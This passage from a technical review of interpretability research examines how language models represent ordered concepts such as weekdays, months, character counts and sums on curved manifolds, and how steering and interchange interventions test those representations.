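The near-perfect correlations for letters and ages are weak evidence of meaningful geometry in the model, because the team supplied the order of the points when fitting the curves for these two tasks. The pattern in the table could arise without any such geometry. If the model represented 24 letters in 24 unrelated, perpendicular directions and always gave all the probability to the right letter, neighbouring letters would be equally far apart in both spaces. Distances along both curves would then grow with the number of steps and correlate almost perfectly, while straight-line distances would correlate poorly because all pairs of letters would be the same distance apart. For weekdays and months, the team took the order from the first two principal components, so those results are more informative.

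The steering measure has a different weakness, because it compares each output with the nearest point on the behaviour manifold, wherever that point is. A path that stayed at Monday and then jumped to Thursday would score perfectly, because both ends lie on the manifold. The evidence that the values change in order therefore comes from the example plots.

If we divide the totals by 50, the typical overlap between an output and the nearest natural one, Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), works out to about 0.99 for weekdays with manifold steering and 0.98 with the straight line. A third of the weekday pairs are neighbours, for which the two routes should nearly coincide. The difference is much clearer for ages, where the overlaps are 0.90 and 0.76 respectively.

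The straight-line baseline is also at a disadvantage because it replaces the whole activation with a point between two averages, which erases everything specific to the prompt, including information unrelated to the answer. Manifold steering changes only the 64 principal components and keeps the rest of the prompt's own activation. A fairer baseline would follow a straight line within the same 64 components. Some of manifold steering's advantage probably comes from following the curve, since the baseline's outputs jump in ways that lost context alone would not explain, but the experiment doesn't measure how much.

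### Searching from the output side

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the behaviour manifold and searching for activations that would make the model produce the outputs along it. The search started from a straight line and used no information about the activation curve. If it still ended up near the curve, that would be evidence that producing those outputs requires a curved path of activations.

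The paths moved towards the curve. With the curve as the reference, they had an R² of 0.77 for weekdays (compared with 0.42 for straight lines), 0.75 for months (compared with 0.32) and 0.78 for letters (compared with 0.23). For ages, the R² was only 0.47 (compared with 0.24).

This is a better control than comparing two prepared routes, but some constraints helped the search find the curve. The search could change only the first 32 principal components of the task's activations, which contain most of the curve. For months, letters and ages, a small penalty also kept the path's distance from the origin close to that of the endpoints. The R² doesn't count differences in directions along which the curve barely varies, so a path could leave the curve in those directions without lowering its score.

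The team describes all three procedures as ways of measuring distance in activation space. A straight line is the shortest route if distance is measured the same way everywhere. Manifold steering corresponds to counting steps as longer where natural activations are rare. If ρ is the density of natural activations at a point, a step there counts as 1/√(αρ + β) times its ordinary length, where α and β are constants. With α = 1 and β = 0.01, a step through empty space counts as about ten times as long as one where ρ is 1, so a detour along the curve is shorter by this measure. In the reverse search, the length of a step is how much it changes the output. However, the team fitted splines in the experiments and did not calculate shortest routes from a density, so the framework is more an interpretation of the results than a source of predictions.

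### Words on a grid

The same paper tests surfaces with a task whose geometry exists only in the prompt. The task assigns unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the points of a 5-by-5 grid. Llama-3.1-8B then receives a list of 2,048 words produced by a random walk between neighbouring points. Earlier work had shown that a model's activations come to reflect such a grid after enough steps. Word counts from training can't explain this arrangement, because ordinary text doesn't relate these words to each other as a grid.

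Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a surface to the averages for the 25 points. Moving along one coordinate of the surface shifted the predictions vertically on the grid and left the horizontal position almost unchanged, and moving along the other did the opposite. Moving along straight lines again made the predictions jump. The method also worked on a 9-by-9 cylinder, where one direction wraps around. The researchers supplied the grid coordinates when fitting the surface. The experiment therefore shows that a known layout can be used for control, but not that the method can discover the layout.

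A smaller experiment with Llama-3.1-70B grouped weekday questions by the number of days to add, up to 20. Larger numbers made the model less certain, and the groups' activations formed a stack of circles. Steering around one of the first three circles changed the model's answer from day to day in order, and the probabilities were more spread out on the circles for larger numbers. Position around the circle and certainty therefore look like separate coordinates, which a single direction per day would not reveal.

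### Colours and temperatures in Llama

In most of these tasks, the model outputs the value that the intervention changes. Bhalla and colleagues also used tasks in which the output depends on the value less directly. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to name a colour from its six-character hex code or to describe a temperature in words, and moved its activations between the averages for different colours or temperatures. The answers changed smoothly and predictably.

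This suggests that later layers can use the intermediate activations to do more than repeat a label. But the main text reports no straight-line baseline, and one of the examples goes from Wednesday to Thursday. A curve and a straight line are almost the same between neighbouring values, so smooth output there is little evidence of curvature.

### Steering a predicted distribution

*The Shape of Beliefs* describes a task in which a successful intervention has to change one property of the output and preserve another. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched that distribution. Activations for lists with a standard deviation of 100 but different means formed a curve.

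The researchers then tried to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500 without changing the standard deviation. A steering vector pointing from the average activation for a mean of 300 to the average for 700 moved the mean but made the distribution much wider. A spline through the average activations for intermediate means kept the standard deviation far closer to 100. This test is more demanding than replacing one day with another, because the standard deviation of the output measures the side effects of steering.

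Steering with a single vector doesn't have to widen the distribution. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of the number k is, up to a constant, kμ/σ² − k²/2σ². The mean appears only in the first term, so adding an amount proportional to k to each number's score shifts the mean without changing the spread. A single steering vector could do this if the last layers allowed it, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. The researchers tried two vectors, one between averages and one between linear probes, and both widened the distribution. A vector optimised for the task would be a stronger baseline.

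The model can also predict a wide distribution without being steered. When the numbers in a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted distribution widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The model therefore leaves the curve on which the standard deviation is 100 as it moves between the two predictions. Steering along that curve is useful for keeping the spread fixed, but it doesn't imitate how the model updates its prediction.

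The team also steered along a path built from linear field probes, which measure how well each possible mean fits the activation. This preserved the spread only for means between about 300 and 500. They found that adding the separate effects of changing the mean and changing the spread did not give the right activation for both changes together. This contradicts the additive mixture of manifolds if mean and spread count as separate concepts, but if they are two coordinates of one concept, a researcher just has to fit a surface to their combinations.

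An independent researcher has since repeated the study and reproduced its main result, that straight-line steering widens the distribution while steering along the spline largely preserves its width. Simple addition also failed again. Some details about the probes did not replicate. In the original study, probes interpolated between neighbouring means closely matched the trained probes, but the reproduction found a much weaker match, even with the original team's code. The reproduction confirms the main result only for this one task and does not change the baselines.

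### Changing pictures with a block

All the experiments so far start from labelled values. A block-sparse featurizer finds its blocks without labels, so steering within a block would show that the method can control something nobody specified in advance. Fel and colleagues tried this with SDXL, a text-to-image model. They moved activations within single blocks and generated the corresponding images, including examples of pretzels, hats and coffee.

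The evidence is a set of images. The researchers call the control "interpretable" in the abstract, but say that the axes of their image grids are not. A user can see what a block affects by looking at the results, but can't predict what a step in a particular direction will do. Selected images also can't show how often steering succeeds, or how it compares with changing the same number of SAE atoms. Answering those questions would require images from randomly chosen blocks and a measure of what else changes in each.

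### Would any path through real activations work?

A fitted curve passes through or near averages of real activations, which the network handles well because it produces similar ones itself. Both main results of the weekday experiment would also appear if Llama represented the seven days in seven perpendicular directions, each with its own detector. Steering along a curve through the averages in calendar order would still change the answer from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, because the researcher drew the curve in that order. On the straight line between the Monday and Thursday averages, only those two detectors would respond, so the answer would jump straight from Monday to Thursday.

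If the weekdays lay on a flat circle and later layers used only the angle, the straight path from Monday to Thursday would also pass through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. The midpoint of that path is 77 degrees from Monday, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but only about a fifth of the normal distance from the centre, so the model's output might be less certain there. The jumps that Wurgaft and colleagues observed are therefore evidence against the simplest version of the circle, at least near the output. They are consistent with either a separate direction for each day or a curve with ripples in many dimensions. In the earlier experiments on Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues intervened in early layers and found that the answer did depend on the angle, so the representation may change closer to the output.

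The reverse search doesn't distinguish these possibilities either, because even with seven separate detectors, making the outputs pass through Tuesday and Wednesday would require activations near the averages for those days.

Wurgaft and colleagues fit their weekday curve through all seven averages, but leaving one out would be more informative. If a curve fitted to only six days still produced "Wednesday" between Tuesday and Thursday, separate directions would be a poor explanation, because a curve fitted without Wednesday would be unlikely to point along Wednesday's direction. Ages would suit this test better, since there are 91 values and many could be held out. As a control, researchers could apply the same procedure to unrelated words in an arbitrary order, where the missing word should not appear. The objection that separate directions explain the result applies less to the mountain-car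 curve, because its averages cover about 100 closely spaced positions of a continuous quantity.

Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose concepts whose structure is already known and appears directly in the next token. They leave refusal, sycophancy and persuasion to future work. For these behaviors, the relevant output is a whole passage, and nobody knows what shape to fit. Their suggestion that curved geometry explains the side effects of ordinary steering vectors is therefore untested on the behaviors people most want to steer.

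They also note that all their interventions change the output directly. At layer 28, the addition is probably finished, and the activation mainly represents the answer. Moving it can change the model's answer without affecting the earlier calculation. To test the calculation, researchers have to change an intermediate quantity, such as one of the Fourier components of a sum, and check whether the later steps respond as they would under the proposed algorithm.

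## Circuit studies: whether the network computes with the geometry

A circuit study identifies which parts of a network compute each intermediate quantity in a calculation and how later parts use it. Two detailed circuit studies reach different conclusions about whether a model computes with its geometry. In one, a model compares two quantities by rotating one curve onto another. In the other, a model represents the months on a circle but does not use the circle to add months.

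### When to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often wrap at a fixed width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks. It receives only tokens, which don't indicate how many characters they contain. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks.

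Suppose each line can hold 50 characters and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word, "aluminum", and the space before it would bring the total to 51, so the model should break the line. If the next word were "tin", the total would be 46 and the word would fit. The model therefore needs the current count, the line width (which it has to infer from earlier lines), the difference between them, and the length of a word it has not yet written.

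The researchers stripped the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

### The character count as a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95 percent of their variance. A linear probe can still predict the count with an R² of 0.985, so here too, a successful probe doesn't mean the concept lies along one direction.

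The team had first noticed the count through a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, with 10 million atoms in its dictionary. Ten of these atoms respond to position in the line. One fires at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. For most counts, two atoms are active. Rebuilding the activations from the ten atoms alone gives almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the atoms' directions. In Bhalla and colleagues' terms for SAEs, this is mild dilution.

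Attention heads build the curve together. Each head's output is a weighted average of transformed inputs, so it can't add much curvature that the inputs lack. In the first layer, each important head writes along a nearly straight ray, and the rays add up to a curve. By default, the heads attend to the previous line break. Each shifts its attention to recent tokens after a different number of tokens, which gives it a rough estimate of the distance from the line break. The heads then correct the estimate for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

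### Why the curve has ripples

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a rippled curve in a few dimensions is the best compromise for storing a count with 150 possible values. The values have to be far enough apart for the model to tell 41 from 42. A straight line would be the simplest option, but the largest counts would then need very long vectors, and the transformer's normalisation steps, which rescale activations, would squeeze those vectors back together. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate them well, but it would use 150 dimensions and place 41 no closer to 42 than to any other count.

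We can see the effect in an idealised version with 150 counts evenly spaced around a closed loop of radius 1. On a plain circle, neighbours are 2.4 degrees apart and the distance between them is 0.042. Now suppose the curve has six dimensions, with equal shares for waves that complete one, two and three cycles. The cosine similarity of two counts separated by an angle θ is

(cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ) / 3

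Every vector still has length 1, but the distance between neighbours has grown to 0.090. This wider spacing makes distant counts interfere with each other. The similarity between two vectors falls to zero when their counts are 19 apart, reaches −0.44 at about 31 and returns to about zero at 50. The researchers call this pattern ringing, and found it in the model's average activations, in the probes and in the atoms.

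They also reproduced the ringing without a language model, in a simulation where 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their near neighbours in a sequence and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, so packing ordered values into a few dimensions is enough to cause ripples. The pressure to pack may not have caused them in Haiku, though, because word statistics also produce rippled curves, as Karkada and colleagues found for months and years.

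### Comparing two counts by rotating one

The model uses the geometry most clearly when it computes how close the text is to the edge. At each line break, it stores the width of the line just finished on a second curve, similar in shape to the first. An attention head then compares the two curves. It multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and each earlier token's activation by another, and the dot product of the results determines how much it attends to that earlier token.

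In the idealised circle, let count i sit at an angle of 2.4i degrees and width k at 2.4k degrees. If the head rotates the counts forward by 12 degrees, which is five characters, the dot product is

cos(2.4° × (k − i − 5))

This is largest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width. A one-dimensional code can't do this, because the dot product of two positions on a line is proportional to i × k, which keeps growing. The ripples also let the head respond more selectively. When the width is 10 characters away from the best match, the plain circle still gives 0.91, while the six-dimensional curve gives 0.63.

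Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way and called them boundary heads. Before the head applies its matrices, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards the similarity reaches almost 1, peaking where the width is slightly larger than the count. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost none of this pattern.

The rotation also limits the curve's shape, since one matrix has to move every point along the curve by the same number of characters. Most rippled curves don't allow this, but a curve made of sines and cosines does, because the matrix can rotate each frequency by its own angle. In Haiku, Fourier components explain at most 10 percent less of the variance than the same number of principal components. Part of the gap arises because the spacing changes with the count.

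One boundary head is not enough to separate all the distances. For example, the output of one head is nearly the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs separates all the distances the researchers considered.

The geometry is simpler for the final decision, whether to break the line. Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and neither curve bends much, so one direction per quantity is almost an adequate description. If we treat the two quantities as axes, a diagonal line separates the words that fit from those that don't. Such a boundary, calculated from averages, predicted real line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

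### What the interventions confirmed

Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace containing the count. This made the model's predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break, and removing a random subspace of the same size had no comparable effect. They then edited the aluminum prompt, subtracting the average activation for a count of 42 and adding the average for another count. Changing six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Similar edits to the number of characters remaining also worked.

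These experiments show that the model uses the information in the subspace. Like manifold steering, they move between averages of real activations, so they would also succeed if the network had a separate detector for each range of counts. The evidence for rotation comes from the weights of the boundary heads.

The team also used the mechanism to predict a failure. Some counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes, where counting may have to start somewhere other than a line break. When the team inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, those heads attended less to the line break, and this disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had a moderate effect, and a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 before any insertion, usually remained the most likely token. The few strings that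 badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters. Strings that pulled more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

### Two descriptions of one computation

The same mechanism can be described with atoms or with curves. In terms of atoms, a boundary head is a table of how strongly each count atom matches each width atom. With ten of each, each head's table would have 100 entries. In terms of curves, the head rotates one curve by a fixed number of characters. Gurnee and colleagues call this a duality and consider both descriptions accurate apart from reconstruction error.

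Featurizers find atoms automatically, but describing the computation with atoms breaks one simple operation into many small interactions, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". The curve is much easier to understand, but someone has to know which quantity it represents. That is manageable for a character count but may not be for a concept with no obvious scale.

The project's history illustrates the second drawback. The team began with probes and interventions but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they did not yet know that the model stores the line width separately, on the line-break tokens. They learned where to look from the atoms. But dozens of atoms seemed loosely related to line breaks, and the team could work out their roles only by using text with controlled widths.

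Gurnee and colleagues call for methods that find such curves without supervision, which block-sparse featurizers are designed to do. Blocks of two to four dimensions would have difficulty capturing the curve for the count, because it takes six dimensions to capture 95 percent of the curve's variance.

Their results are also relevant to the concern that larger dictionaries cut a manifold into finer pieces. Dictionaries of three sizes learned count atoms with very similar ranges, although some atoms split by line width. The researchers suggest that the start of the line anchors the atoms. A closed circle has no such anchor, so the atoms for weekdays could still differ between training runs.

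### The counting curve in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, which limits what outsiders can check. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The GPT-2 models predicted at most 20 percent of the line breaks. Gemma 2 9B predicted 78 percent, and Pythia-410M predicted 64 percent though it is smaller than the largest GPT-2, so training data probably matters more than size alone.

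Linear probes recovered the count with an R² of 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B, and the averages again lay on smooth curves. The signal was strongest at layer 3 or later in all seven models that T-Tech probed, but in Haiku it was already strong after the first two layers. Automatic labels for the SAE atoms were often plausible but did not describe their role in tracking position.

The replication supports the curve but not the rotation, because T-Tech made no interventions and did not analyse attention heads. It also used a single width, so the count and the number of characters remaining always add up to 150, and the probes can't show which one the model tracks.

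### Six months after August

If months lie on a circle, there is an obvious way to add them. Small transformers trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, learn to add angles, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. They store the sine and cosine of each angle and combine them by multiplication, using identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

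With 30 degrees per month, August is at 240 degrees and six months is 180 degrees. The sum is 420 degrees, which is the same angle as 60 degrees, the position of February.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B does this in *Arithmetic in the Wild* and found that it does not. The model calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The study comes from Goodfire and several universities, and some of its researchers also wrote Goodfire's papers on SAEs, steering and block-sparse featurizers. The result deserves some extra credence because it complicates their own programme.

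### Interchange interventions

The main method is the interchange intervention, which copies part of the activation from one prompt into another and checks whether the answer changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Take "two months after April" as the original prompt and "six months after October" as the source. The prediction depends on which quantity the copied part contains:

- If it contains the starting month, the model should calculate two months after October and answer December.
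- If it contains the number to add, the model should calculate six months after April and answer October.
- If it contains the result, the model should answer April, as it would for the source prompt.

To find the right part, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search. It learns a matrix R whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, and replaces the original activation h with

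h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

where h′ is the activation from the source prompt. The change affects only the k-dimensional subspace that the columns span. Training adjusts R until the swaps produce the predicted answers, and the score is the share of correct answers on pairs of prompts left out of training. The subspaces had up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays, and up to 16 for hours and ordinary addition.

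The important change occurs at the last token of the prompt, in the MLP of layer 18, which is the part of the layer that contains its neurons and processes each token separately. The table shows how often the swaps succeeded just before and after this MLP.

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Number to add, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
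| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, swaps of the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often. This drop is stronger evidence than high scores alone, because the search optimises the subspace to produce the desired answers. That optimisation can't easily explain a sharp change across the same MLP in four separately trained tasks.

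Feucht and colleagues also used probes to look for the circle. They found it throughout the network at the token for the starting month or day. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the sum had appeared. But they probed only the first five principal components, so they could have missed a circle in components with less variance. Swapping activations between tasks gives better evidence against addition on the month circle.

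### Swapping sums between months and numbers

If the model turns a question about months into ordinary addition, the intermediate result from an addition prompt should also work in a prompt about months. Feucht and colleagues copied the result from "6+8=" into prompts about months and expected the answer February, since 14 is two months past December. At layer 18, this succeeded about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention. The success rate was at least 40 percent for all three cyclic tasks.

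They then did the reverse, copying the result from "six months after August" into an addition prompt. The model produced 14, or sometimes 114, and the intervention never made the name of a month more likely. Across month prompts, the expected sum or that sum plus 100 appeared more than 60 percent of the time. The extra hundred may appear because calendar questions never involve sums that large, so the copied activation doesn't specify the hundreds digit.

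This experiment distinguishes between the two algorithms. On a circle of 12 months, sums of 9 and 21 would occupy the same point, since both are September. When the activations for these sums were copied into an addition prompt, the model produced different numbers, so it had not yet wrapped the sum around the year. In prompts that Llama answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", the copied activation still produced the correct sum 63 percent of the time. In those cases, the model failed when it converted the sum to a month.

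The model's mistakes follow the same pattern. With offsets of up to 24 months, it was always right when the sum was 12 or less and right 55 percent of the time when it was larger. A rotation would treat both cases alike. The errors are weaker evidence than the swaps, though, because wrapping around isn't always difficult for similar models. Llama 3 8B got almost every month question right in the study by Engels and colleagues, which used a different prompt and compared only the scores of valid month names.

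The weekday results are less consistent. The swaps between weekdays and numbers fit best if Monday is 5, but steering works best if Saturday is 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They chose each numbering to fit the results, so the months and hours are stronger evidence for the addition account.

### Circles with the wrong periods

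The network represents the sum itself on circles, but their periods are those of decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary addition to recover the sine and cosine of 2πn/T for a sum n and many periods T. The clearest periods included 2, 5, 10 and 20, and the researchers also used 50 and 100. When they applied the same probes to months, weekdays and hours, the sums again formed circles.

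The angles below show what the different periods do with the sums 2, 4 and 14.

| Period | Sum of 2 | Sum of 4 | Sum of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 144° | 288° | 288° |
| 10 | 72° | 144° | 144° |
| 20 | 36° | 72° | 252° |
| 12 (months) | 60° | 120° | 60° |

A circle with period 12 would put 14 at the same point as 2 and give February directly. The circle with period 10 instead puts 14 at the same point as 4, because they have the same last digit, and the circle with period 20 separates them. Together, the circles place each sum on a single curve in many dimensions. The short periods make neighbouring sums easier to tell apart, and the long ones show roughly how large the sum is.

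### Twenty-eight shared neurons

To find what computes the sum, the team looked for neurons in the layer-18 MLP whose outputs lie largely in the subspace for the result. For addition, they found 28 such neurons, about 0.2 percent of the MLP's total. All the neurons they found for months and weekdays were among these 28, as were all but one of those for hours.

They then set the activations of these neurons to zero, and separately did the same to all the other neurons in the MLP.

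| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |

The figures for the cyclic tasks cover offsets of up to one full cycle. Removing thousands of other neurons did far less damage than removing these 28. But accuracy without the 28 stayed above chance, which is 8 percent for months, so other parts of the model also contribute. The researchers chose the cut-off for including a neuron by eye and think they missed some with long periods, since most of the new errors in addition involved large numbers.

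The neurons fall into groups that fire with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron adds a vector to the circle that has the same period, and its activation sets the vector's length. The vectors in a group add up to one that points at roughly the correct angle. Two of the neurons track whether the numerical sum is odd or even. Setting only those two to zero shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

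This is direct evidence, from weights and individual neurons as well as plots, that the network computes with circles. The computation can also be described without circles, as 28 neurons with periodic responses, which is the same duality as in the line-breaking study.

### A tenfold push

Feucht and colleagues also steered the model with the probes trained on addition. For each period, they rotated the activation to the angle of a chosen sum, then ran the remaining layers. For example, changing the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June.

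On average, the answers moved to the chosen targets in all four tasks, but the intervention also had to enlarge each circle to ten times its natural radius. Results for individual prompts were noisier. Steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" and largely failed with "three months after January".

The transfer from addition to calendars is impressive, since the probes were never fitted to calendar questions. But the intervention needed ten times the normal radius, which weakens the result because activations that large are far from anything the network normally produces. Ordinary steering vectors are often criticized for the same problem. The researchers suggest that the Fourier features at layer 18 may not fully override what later layers do. The probes may also miss part of the sum. Swaps between tasks needed no amplification, so they are better evidence that later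 layers use the sum in its natural form.

### Do these results conflict with the weekday circles?

The successful interventions on circles in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* changed the day or month named in the prompt, in early layers. They replaced one of the inputs to the sum, and an accurate change of input should change the answer whichever algorithm follows. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28, after the calculation. The three studies therefore looked at different stages:

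| Stage | Position in the prompt | Layers | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month or day | Its own token | Early | Circle with the calendar's period |
| Sum | Last token | About 18 | Circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 |
| Answer | Last token | 22 to 25 onwards | Circle with the calendar's period |

The measurements are compatible, since two findings by Engels and colleagues fit the sequence in the table. In Mistral 7B, they also found that attention copies the starting value to the last token, where MLPs then compute the answer. At layer 25 they found a circle for the answer, but it became visible only after they subtracted what the starting day and the number of days explained separately.

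Engels and colleagues interpreted the circles as the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, an interpretation that now looks wrong for Llama-3.1-8B. It could still be right for the models they tested, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, since Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and don't assume that others work the same way. Feucht and colleagues also tested only questions that add forwards, so the model might use the circle differently for subtraction or for finding the interval between two months.

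Gurnee and colleagues found atoms that took part in the computation and then asked what shape they formed, whereas researchers first saw the month circle in a plot and then inferred an algorithm from it. Someone who applied a featurizer to layer 18 and coloured the points by the month of the answer could miss the decimal circles, because 2 and 14 give the same month but have different last digits. Colouring by the sum would reveal the circles, but the researcher would first have to suspect that the model was adding ordinary numbers.

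How the model converts 14 to February remains unexplained. The month circle in the later layers might take part in the conversion, or it might only reflect how the month names the model is about to output are arranged. Interchange interventions between layers 18 and 25 could distinguish these possibilities by showing at which layer sums of 2 and 14 stop having different effects, and whether the circle is already present at that layer.
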